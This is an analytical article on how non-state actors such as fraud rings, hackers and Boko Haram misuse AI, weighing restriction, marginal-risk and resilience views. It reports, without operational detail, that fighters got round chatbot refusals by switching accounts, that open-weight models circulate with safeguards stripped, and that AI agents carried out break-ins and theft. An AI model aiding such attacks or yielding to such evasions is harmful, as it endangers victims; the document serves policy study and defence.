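# Malicious uses of AI by non-state actors, and what can be done about them

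## Who misuses AI, and how its contribution is measured

Malicious use of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people or weaken their security. Fraudsters use cloned voices to talk victims into paying, hackers use software agents to search stolen databases, and marketing firms fill invented news sites with articles for paying clients. This definition excludes accidents, in which a system fails a user who meant no harm, and slower social effects such as lost jobs.

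The modern debate began in February 2018 with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. Its 26 authors, most of them from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI, considered technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years. They expected AI to reduce the skilled labour that familiar attacks require, so that more people could carry them out, attacks could be more frequent, and more targets would be worth attacking. For example, a spear-phishing message, a fraudulent message written for one particular victim, took skilled research, so an attacker had to choose between sending a few good messages and many crude ones. Software that does the research with little human effort, and that anyone can copy, makes it easier to send many good ones. Brundage and colleagues also foresaw attacks that most people could never manage unaided,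 such as imitating a particular person's voice, and they suspected that anonymity and distance from the victim would make some people more willing to attack.

The systems have changed a good deal since then. A chatbot is a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, that answers questions and writes prose or computer code on request. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents that scouted, broke into and robbed several victims in parallel for hours or days at a time. Specialised biology models, which learn from data on proteins or genomes, predict or design molecules. Users have generally needed training to operate them,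 but chat interfaces and agents can now operate some of them on a user's behalf.

A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor its use, refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers) are public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards (the measures that prevent, detect or stop misuse) more easily than those of a hosted model.

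Almost all of this technology is dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that searches software for flaws helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the thief who wants to break in. Brundage and colleagues compared AI in this respect to human intelligence. Developers cannot simply leave the harmful part out, because the same abilities serve both ends.

### Who counts as a non-state actor

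A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government. These actors can be sorted by aim. Fraud rings and extortion gangs want money. Terrorist groups use violence to frighten the public or force political change, while hacktivists pursue political aims through hacking and leaks. Some private firms sell surveillance or influence as a service. The aims of lone individuals vary more, and may include advancing a cause, acting on a grudge, or getting sexual images of a classmate.

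People who share any of these aims can differ in skill and resources, and those differences matter more than the aims for judging what AI adds. Someone without training in the field may lack knowledge that a chatbot can supply. An experienced gang has the knowledge but lacks time. A group that wants a biological weapon may have read everything and still lack materials, premises and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and is hard to write down. Skill also used to help investigators guess who was behind an attack. Anthropic no longer treats it as a reliable sign, because a hacktivist, a criminal group and a state espionage operator among its cases all ran similar campaigns.

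Whether an operation counts as state or non-state depends on whom it serves, and some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic removed the account of a media coordinator in the Central African Republic who worked for an influence branch of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Wagner began as a contractor, but Anthropic judged that Russian foreign intelligence had taken control of the branch, so the coordinator's work counts as state activity. A French advertising agency sold articles slanted to suit clients with differing politics, and Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed it. Its work counts as non-state activity unless a client proves to be a government ministry. Since an organisation's status can change with its client or controller, it makes more sense to classify each operation than each organisation.

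Under this test, a commercial surveillance vendor that builds and sells a spying tool for profit acts as a private firm, while a police force that uses the tool against dissidents acts as a state.

Students who hack in the hope of getting a job are harder to classify. Two undergraduates in the Chinese province of Hunan belonged to a group that, by Anthropic's account, targeted roughly fifty organisations. One of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking role at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of what the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. Yet the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, and Anthropic names no agency that ordered the work. Seeking a hacking job does not make the students state actors, so they count as non-state unless evidence of a government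 order appears, though a careful count would list them as doubtful.

Some armed groups govern territory, collecting taxes and running workshops much as a government does, as the Islamic State did in Iraq and Syria. The Islamic State still counts as a non-state actor because other states did not recognise it as a government and it did not act for any of them. However, its resources were closer to a small army's than a lone attacker's, so evidence about novices is a poor guide to what such a group could do with AI.

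### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would achieve without it. A chatbot that provides a dangerous fact gives no uplift to someone who would have found it in a library within ten minutes. Organizations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the gains of one model version over another. To assess uplift, Anthropic's investigators look at speed, scale and depth.

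Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio:

*U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people with ordinary tools*

A *U* of 1 means AI gave no help, and a *U* of 5 means a fivefold gain. If people without AI score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before. The ratio makes different tasks comparable, but it doesn't show the starting success rate. Raising that rate from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a *U* of 5, while raising it from 40% to 80% gives a *U* of only 2 but adds a hundred times as many successes for the same number of attempts.

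The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what search engines, books, older software and other models already make possible. A new chatbot may give a novice large uplift over a search engine and still carry little marginal risk if a free rival already offers the same help. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. An analyst states the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then shows what risk the release adds, how hard that risk is to defend against, and which assumptions the analysis relies on. Many earlier studies did not demonstrate marginal risk when judged this way, though the paper describes them as incomplete and not necessarily wrong.

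One problem with the comparison is that its baseline shifts with each release. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the risk left by the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after the tenth the risk is about 2.6 times its original level. Open-weight models can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose safeguards users can weaken through further training, and whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a user gets past them. A comparison made on release day would miss the harm made possible by later training.

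### Expected harm

Neither uplift nor marginal risk, as people usually estimate them, gives an amount of damage. A simple product does:

*expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success*

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and succeed twice on average. If AI raises the chance to 3%, they succeed three times. If AI also draws in new attackers or lets existing ones work faster, so that attempts rise to 150, the average rises to 4.5 successes. If it also helps attackers pick richer victims, so that each success does a third more harm, the total harm equals that of six of the original successes.

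AI can affect every term in the product, but a trial that compares people with and without AI normally measures only the chance of success. Newcomers can lower the average chance of success while increasing the number of victims. If the fifty extra attempts come from beginners who succeed 1% of the time, they add 0.5 successes to the 3 expected from the original hundred attackers with AI. The total rises to 3.5, but the average chance per attempt falls from 3% to about 2.3%.

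*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI changes the total risk from hacking. The researchers split attempts into the number of attackers and the attacks each one makes in a year, then estimated every term in the calculation for nine scenarios, first without AI and then with it. Nine security specialists supplied estimates for one scenario, and the researchers experimented with using language models as experts for the wider set. The AI of the time raised the estimated total risk in seven scenarios, and no single term explained the rise across all of them. The human specialists disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the disputed terms are also the ones that trials leave out. Murray and colleagues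 advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

### What each kind of evidence can hide

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for a model. It is cheap to run, repeatable and fast enough to keep up with new releases. But a model scores too high if it saw the questions during training, and too low if testers did not push it hard. Bengio and colleagues note reports that outsiders got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The most important limitation is that a benchmark does not involve an attacker. Red-teaming, in which testers try to extract forbidden content, has much the same gap. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that the exercise ends when the content appears, and that testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

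A randomised trial supplies that comparison. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work either with AI or with the internet alone, and compare the results. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the control group may use AI anyway, because search engines now include AI answers and volunteers can open a chatbot at home. This will usually make AI look less useful than it is. Volunteers may also try less hard than someone committed to a cause. For weapons, law and ethics rule out the real task, so researchers substitute a harmless one, such as growing a low-risk bacterium, and have to assume that the result carries over. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and heard that the models, and the public's skill with them, change faster than a trial can finish.

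Researchers also disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed effects. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05, to guard against fragile findings. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 and ask for trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect, because missing a model that enables an attacker to cause a catastrophe would do more harm than a false alarm. Their priority seems right for rare and very large harms. But their example of an effect worth detecting is a fivefold gain, and a trial planned around that figure could easily miss a doubling, so a small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that AI is harmless.

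Companies' threat reports describe real attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is or how much the ordinary offender gains from AI.

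A provider can see the planning stage, which victims and police seldom see. But it cannot see what happens to an influence campaign after it goes live, or follow an attacker who moves to a downloaded model. It also has no control group to show what attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic estimates that lone operators ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The estimate is informed, but the company has an interest in how the public sees its products. Anthropic also warns against treating the AI's autonomy as a measure of severity, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

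Court and police records can draw on seized devices and sworn testimony, so they are a strong source on what an offender asked a model and what resulted. But they often appear years later, cover only people who came to the attention of the authorities, and may not show whether the offender would have managed without AI. Interviews can reveal motives and abandoned plans that logs don't contain, though people forget, boast and choose what to admit. Incident databases collect reported cases. In the one kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, monthly reports involving AI-generated content have risen sharply since 2021. The rise could reflect more crime, more press attention, or both. Such databases also miss cases because fraud victims are often too embarrassed to tell anyone.

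### The international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the broadest assessment of this evidence, but it makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

Bengio and colleagues find that malicious use of AI already does real harm, but that nobody has measured how much. They regard fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent as well documented, but found little systematic data on how often these happen. Criminals use AI in hacking, but it was uncertain whether this had made attacks more frequent or more severe. In experiments, AI-written text can be as persuasive as human writing, but the use of AI for manipulation outside experiments was documented but not widespread.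 Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and it remained hard to say how far material obstacles still hold novices back. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

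The assessment draws on evidence from before December 2025, and its account of hacking is now the most outdated part. At that time, Bengio and colleagues knew of no reported attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. By September 2026, Anthropic had described operations in which AI agents did the scouting, break-in and theft with minimal supervision, although people still chose most of the targets and decided how to make money from the stolen data.

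## Three views of the danger and of the right response

Writers on malicious use fall roughly into three camps. Those who hold the restriction view think misuse is serious enough to justify limiting access to dangerous capabilities at the model. Those who hold the marginal-risk view think AI has so far added little to what malicious actors can do. Those who hold the resilience view think nobody can prevent misuse at the model, so society should harden the targets attackers would choose.

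Extending the product for expected harm shows where they part. The yearly benefit of restricting a model is roughly:

*harm avoided = extra successes due to AI × damage per success × share of them that the restriction prevents*

If AI made possible one extra attack every thousand years, each such attack killed a million people, and a restriction prevented three in ten of them, the restriction would save an average of 300 lives a year. Defenders of restriction argue that the damage from a successful attack can be so large that action is justified even if AI adds few attacks and a restriction prevents only a small share of them. Marginal-risk sceptics doubt that AI adds many successful attacks. Advocates of resilience doubt that a restriction prevents much, because an attacker who meets a refusal can download another model. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for the worst attacks,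 so each camp must argue from indirect evidence.

### The restriction view

The case for restriction runs as follows:

1. The worst attacks have been rare largely because few of the people who wanted to commit them had the skill.
2. AI models supply some of that skill.
3. A few successes could be catastrophic.
4. Proof that AI makes such attacks possible may not arrive until one has happened.
5. Developers should therefore guard dangerous capabilities before the proof arrives.

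AI developers rely most on the scale of the possible damage and the danger of waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards that developers added in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. This reversed the usual burden of proof, since the developer acts unless the evidence shows that the model is harmless. The concern has since spread to governments. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard University's Belfer Center, risk teams at the British and American AI institutes now join developers in treating a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Critics will be able to check the paper against events, unlike most warnings of this kind, because it ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

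There is good evidence that some groups have wanted such weapons. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) lists what US forces found in al-Qaeda's Afghan compounds after the 11 September 2001 attacks, including plans for chemical weapons, laboratories for chemical and biological agents, and videotapes of experiments.

Some terrorism analysts who share the developers' worry admit that earlier fears of terrorist weapons of mass destruction were hype. The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five people and seemed to confirm the fear, but the FBI eventually concluded that a biological weapons researcher employed by the US government had acted alone. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly to keep weapons of mass destruction from reaching al-Qaeda, but Iraq turned out not to have any. The chemical weapons that terrorists later used were crude. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off a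 series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and according to the CIA officer who led operations against the network, the victims died from the blasts, not the gas.

These analysts nevertheless think the present differs from 2003. AI can now design biological agents as well as describe them. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced 16 new viruses that an AI program had designed. The viruses were not pathogens, but earlier terrorists had no such route to new organisms. Terrorist groups also attract people who might be able to use one. Of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had taken scientific or technical degrees. Lastly, the warnings now come from the heads of AI companies rather than from politicians, as they did in 2003. This reason is the least persuasive, since a company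 may gain when the public believes its products are powerful.

The most questionable premise is that a lack of skill has been the main obstacle, and the history these analysts cite counts against it. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters, taxed a population larger than New York City's and drew 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world. Yet between 2015 and 2017 it produced only low-concentration mustard gas. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had also fallen far short of its aims, despite having scientists and money. Groups like these could read the published literature and recruit people who understood it. They failed anyway, so a chatbot that explains the literature would not have removed whatever stopped them.

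Defenders of restriction can reply that these groups lacked help with practical laboratory problems, and that AI models are becoming able to provide it. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) cites some evidence that models outperform experts at answering questions about biological laboratory technique. But answering questions is easier than doing the work, so researchers have also run a laboratory trial with novices.

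Even a defender of the argument who gives up the claim about skill needs at least some evidence that models make an attack more likely. The size of the possible catastrophe is not enough on its own, because we also cannot rule out that a university library could help someone cause one.

### The marginal-risk view

Holders of the marginal-risk view say that this evidence is mostly missing. They reason as follows:

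1. Most of the dangerous information that models give was available before.
2. Intent, materials, practice and organisation limit attackers more than knowledge does.
3. Past alarms about terrorists and new technology proved false.
4. Acting on a false alarm does harm of its own.
5. Governments and developers should therefore restrict a model only where evidence shows that it adds to the risk.

The most careful version comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, whose procedure for assessing marginal risk six of the seven earlier studies it examined failed to complete. Its 25 authors also worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite results:

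| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Altering images into sexual ones without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Risk without open models | Attackers have used automated tools for years | People have long used Photoshop and, more recently, face-swapping tools |
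| Defences without open models | Defenders run the same tools, layer their protections and pay outsiders who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| Risk that open models add | Low, with no known case of malicious users succeeding this way | Considerable, because users can tailor a model to a specific person and then share it with non-experts |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Hard, because many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
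| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing the models already released |

An open-weight model can't be recalled, and this matters far more for the images than it did for the software flaws. A general verdict on open-weight models would therefore be wrong about at least one of the two. The paper also notes that the procedure covers only known risks and offers no way to weigh the added risk of a release against the benefits, so it can't settle on its own whether a developer should release a model.

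Most of the evidence that other things matter more than knowledge comes from studies of terrorist groups. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, examine how the Islamic State adopted earlier technologies. Groups usually begin with clumsy experiments, improve through repetition, reach a point when effective use rises sharply, and then face countermeasures. Much of what they learn is tacit. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs became deadlier through years of trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died, and any surviving manuals could not replace what those engineers knew from practice.

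The group's early efforts with AI look unimpressive by comparison. In June 2025 the magazine of its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared that using AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, but the publisher soon retracted the claim as an error. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's technical advice shallow, and it included a suggestion to ask a chatbot for modest-fashion business ideas. They found little evidence that AI-made propaganda had increased the group's audience or recruitment. They conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but makes the likelier ones, such as propaganda and attack planning, only moderately worse.

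Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They assessed chatbots on capability, availability and effect, three criteria condensed from the features that earlier scholars had said make a technology attractive to terrorists. Chatbots are widely available because they are cheap and easy to use, though only 13% of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, had internet access in 2025. On capability, Glazzard and colleagues found that chatbots make research and propaganda faster but had not yet given terrorists new kinds of attack. The effect on recruits is also doubtful, because people resist persuasion and already face more content than they can read. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, likewise expects AI to lower barriers for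 terrorists gradually and to strengthen counterterrorism tools at the same time.

Past attacks also suggest that advanced knowledge raises death tolls less than one might expect. The researcher who sent the anthrax letters was a leading specialist and killed five people, while the gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 without any training from a terrorist group.

Sceptics add that false alarms do damage. Glazzard and colleagues describe how public fear can reinforce itself until it pushes leaders into bad decisions, with the invasion of Iraq as their main example. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". By May 2026 nobody could yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists had meanwhile turned to knives, vehicles and livestreamed video. Lawson (2026),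 in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that stories of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamic extremism. Security services have limited money and attention, so spending them on imagined AI attacks leaves less for ordinary ones.

The weakest premise here is that most of the information was available before. That premise suits a model that works like a reference book, as most chatbots did in 2023. But a model that can search a company's network or write working code does part of the attacker's job, so it matters little whether the attacker could have looked up how to do it. For this reason, the table's verdict on software flaws is less convincing now. It rested on a lack of known cases and on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift sharply. By July 2026 Rescorla could cite research in which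 open-weight models found and exploited flaws, and Anthropic has since described real break-ins by agents. The procedure is still sound, but analysts need to repeat it as models improve.

The record of false alarms shows that forecasters exaggerate, which is a good reason to discount their forecasts, but it doesn't show that a different technology will fail in the same way. Evidence is also missing partly because few people have looked for it. Glazzard and colleagues cite a review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism in which only one discussed the benefit to terrorists of easier access to information, and only in passing. Broekaert and Clarke warn that the small number of documented plots reflects what researchers can see and doesn't establish that there are no others. Newer work has filled part of the gap. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), for example,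 draws on interviews to describe Boko Haram's use of AI in combat and daily operations.

### The resilience view

A third group thinks that both sides give the model too much attention. Their argument is this:

1. Determined users will get round a model's restrictions or switch to a model without them.
2. Restrictions burden honest users, because the same abilities serve good and bad ends.
3. An attack still has to get past software, suppliers, banks or public health systems, and society can harden these whatever tool the attacker used.
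4. Most of the effort should therefore go into hardening them.

Rescorla, a computer security specialist, makes the bluntest case for the claim about determined users. A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests and can filter what goes in and comes out. He rates these methods "modestly effective", because people can phrase a request in endless ways and a model's behaviour is hard to predict. Users of open-weight models don't even need to remove the safeguards themselves, because other people have already published versions that refuse very little. Rescorla puts the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, about six months to a year behind the best closed ones. So even a perfect restriction on hosted models would only force a well-funded attacker to rent or buy computers and accept slightly worse results.

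Some extremists already see the advantage of running models on their own machines. On the Islamic State's main chat server, Broekaert and Clarke found a supporter who recommended it because no company could report his questions to the police.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect restriction to get harder as the cost of training falls. In 2020 the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would apply to more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps to private citizens. Models can also be stolen, and some countries will probably remain permissive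 even if others require safeguards.

The burden on honest users is clearest in biology. Removing virology from a model may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and researchers who work on disease. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reports a remark by a researcher at the AI developer Google DeepMind that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Defenders of restriction can cite this remark as evidence that the knowledge is dangerous, and defenders of resilience can cite it as evidence that blocking the knowledge would hinder work such as vaccine development.

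Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to find alternatives to restrictions. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, an attacker uses it, the attack has some initial success, and wider damage follows. Restrictions act on the first two steps. Adaptation, their word for everything else, acts on the later ones, and they divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a criminal might use AI to write fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that the criminal struggles to begin. It can train staff to recognise such messages and require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the server can reduce the value of what he steals. These measures work equally well against a criminal who writes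 the emails himself.

The same reasoning leads to different measures for larger threats. Rescorla would give priority to hospitals, power, water and transport, and to widely used free software whose maintainers have little money for security. He would counter biological and chemical weapons in the physical world, through limits on the sale of ingredients, checks on orders for dangerous biological material, and ordinary police and intelligence work. Bernardi and colleagues add backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the electricity grid after an attack.

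This view is weakest in assuming that society can harden these systems well enough and soon enough. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and note that measures against smoking took decades even after its dangers were widely understood. They don't claim that any particular measure in their examples would work. Rescorla sees no complete or easy solution to fraud with cloned voices. Hardening also costs money every year and requires work by thousands of hospitals, software projects and local governments, while a restriction needs the cooperation of a few companies. If a disease spreads from person to person, a remedy that starts after the first infections may come too late for many people.

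Researchers have begun to ask how to tell whether a country is ready. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience to AI, starting by defining the shock and the chain of causes leading to it. It also notes that resilience can mean either preserving a system as it is or changing it to suit new conditions, and a country could do well at one and badly at the other.

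Rescorla's argument about determined users applies only to "sophisticated" users with money. A restriction that a skilled gang can evade may still stop an angry teenager, and supporters of restriction worry most about unskilled attackers.

### People who hold parts of two views

Few of these writers belong entirely to one camp. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, and compare the pair to climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and build flood defences. They recommend that companies release their strongest models in stages to give society time to prepare. Rescorla accepts safeguards on hosted models, and thinks strict rules on mainstream platforms could greatly reduce the volume of sexual images made without consent, even though committed users would move elsewhere. Broekaert and Clarke doubt most predictions of AI-driven terrorism but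 regard open-weight models as one of the most worrying and least studied parts of the problem.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked on the open-model paper, combine the marginal-risk and resilience views in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did, and argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. One reason is that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling something or stealing a password, whereas an email provider can check the sender and the links.

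The marginal-risk and restriction views can also be combined. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses marginal risk to decide how much caution a release needs. For an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, it calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. This approach seems sensible, but it depends on comparisons that most evaluations still don't make.

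### The questions that divide them

The case for restriction depends on whether AI makes the rare attacks that could kill very many people more likely to succeed. Evidence that it helps with fraud or hacking does not settle that, and sceptics can accept that AI makes ordinary crime more productive while denying that it makes a catastrophe more likely. Small effects may matter too. Broekaert and Clarke point out that slightly better propaganda might win over only a handful of supporters, and that a handful could be enough for a deadly attack. A study of audience figures would probably miss an effect of that size.

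According to Rescorla, whether knowledge is the limiting factor depends on the weapon. In a past experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published sources alone, but a real group would still need nuclear material, which is much harder to get. Many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easier to obtain, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous for those doing it. AI help with technique could therefore matter more for these weapons than for nuclear ones, though it would matter less if the techniques depend on practice that written answers can't replace.

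Safeguards are more likely to stop the most dangerous attackers if those attackers are novices, who probably use whatever chatbot is at hand, than if they are well-funded groups, which can run their own models. Safeguards can also help without refusing requests. Glazzard and colleagues note that terrorists' use of AI services may give the authorities advance warning or leave evidence behind. A refusal that drives an attacker to a private model removes that chance, so a provider may sometimes do more good by monitoring a user than by blocking them.

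Safeguards on hosted models do little to stop a determined attacker from doing anything that an existing open-weight model already does well. Broekaert and Clarke quote the analyst Brian Fishman's view that weaker models are enough for many of the tasks that interest violent groups. For abilities that only the newest closed models have, safeguards delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. If that takes six months to a year, the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare.

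AI may not help defenders as much as attackers. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage in hacking for now and may keep it for some time, because they can find the same flaws as defenders and use them before a fix reaches everyone. He also presents an opposing argument from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders with good enough tools will eventually find them all. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 flaws in Firefox. But Mozilla had access to Mythos before attackers did, so one of the best examples of AI helping defenders depended on restricting who could use the model.

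## Use of chatbots in planning terrorist attacks

Guns and bombs accounted for more than four-fifths of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to Subrahmanian, so these are the methods a chatbot could most often help a terrorist with. Until 2026, most of the evidence on terrorists' use of chatbots came from what groups posted online, which reveals much more about their propaganda than their planning. Researchers have since interviewed former members of an armed group in Nigeria and collected cases of individual plots from other countries.

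### AI units inside Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published the fullest account so far, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, in July 2026. It concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. The movement's two rival factions are JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network. The Boko Haram conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

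Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools in use. Foreign jihadists repeatedly visited ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and on one occasion taught a group of roughly 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. They also provided laptops, accounts and later advice. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts.

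Both factions then set up specialised units of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions to commanders or to the unit, whose members consulted the models and sent back answers. The units also managed paid subscriptions and trained commanders. This arrangement can survive the loss of any one member, whereas the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse after its engineers died.

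Former members described using AI before, during and after attacks. They asked it to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, improve explosive devices and help with logistics, and later to review what had gone wrong. One problem ISWAP faced was getting motorcycles across the trenches around fortified bases. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If he is right, AI shortens a slow and dangerous learning process, which sceptics consider one of the main limits on terrorist groups. Some interviewees were open to weapons that cause mass casualties, but the group's use of AI had stayed limited to conventional weapons and tactics.

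The chatbots sometimes refused, but former members called the refusals manageable because trained users could turn to their trainers or switch accounts. Most of this use dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a good deal since. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would still work.

The study has serious limits. It relies on the memories of former members who agreed to talk. Juelich told France 24, for *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that she had worked on the subject for almost a decade and that getting people to open up took a lot of trust. That trust makes honest answers more likely, but it doesn't show what the majority who did not talk would have said. Without chat logs, nobody can check what a model answered or whether anyone followed the advice. It is also unclear when the interviews took place. Small Wars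 Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner places them in 2025 and 2026.

The most important gap is the lack of a comparison showing how much AI improved the group's abilities. Juelich does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. One former fighter recalled that the group sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. A commander might have drawn that conclusion from the losses without AI. Others said that AI had made their bombs more powerful, but the chatbots arrived with foreign trainers, through networks that had long passed on weapons skills, so some of the improvement may have come from the trainers.

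The evidence that the group adopted AI is stronger than the evidence that AI made it more effective. Members of two rival factions described similar units, and Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to show. This evidence of adoption counts against a sceptical view in an unpublished paper by the scholar Thomas Hegghammer, which Glazzard and colleagues cited in May 2026. Hegghammer observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and thought they had no operational need for it.

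### Plots in other countries

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank, has looked for similar evidence in Europe and North America. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, October 2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots there since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part, and does not cover propaganda. Its opening example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the potential planning, but have released few details.

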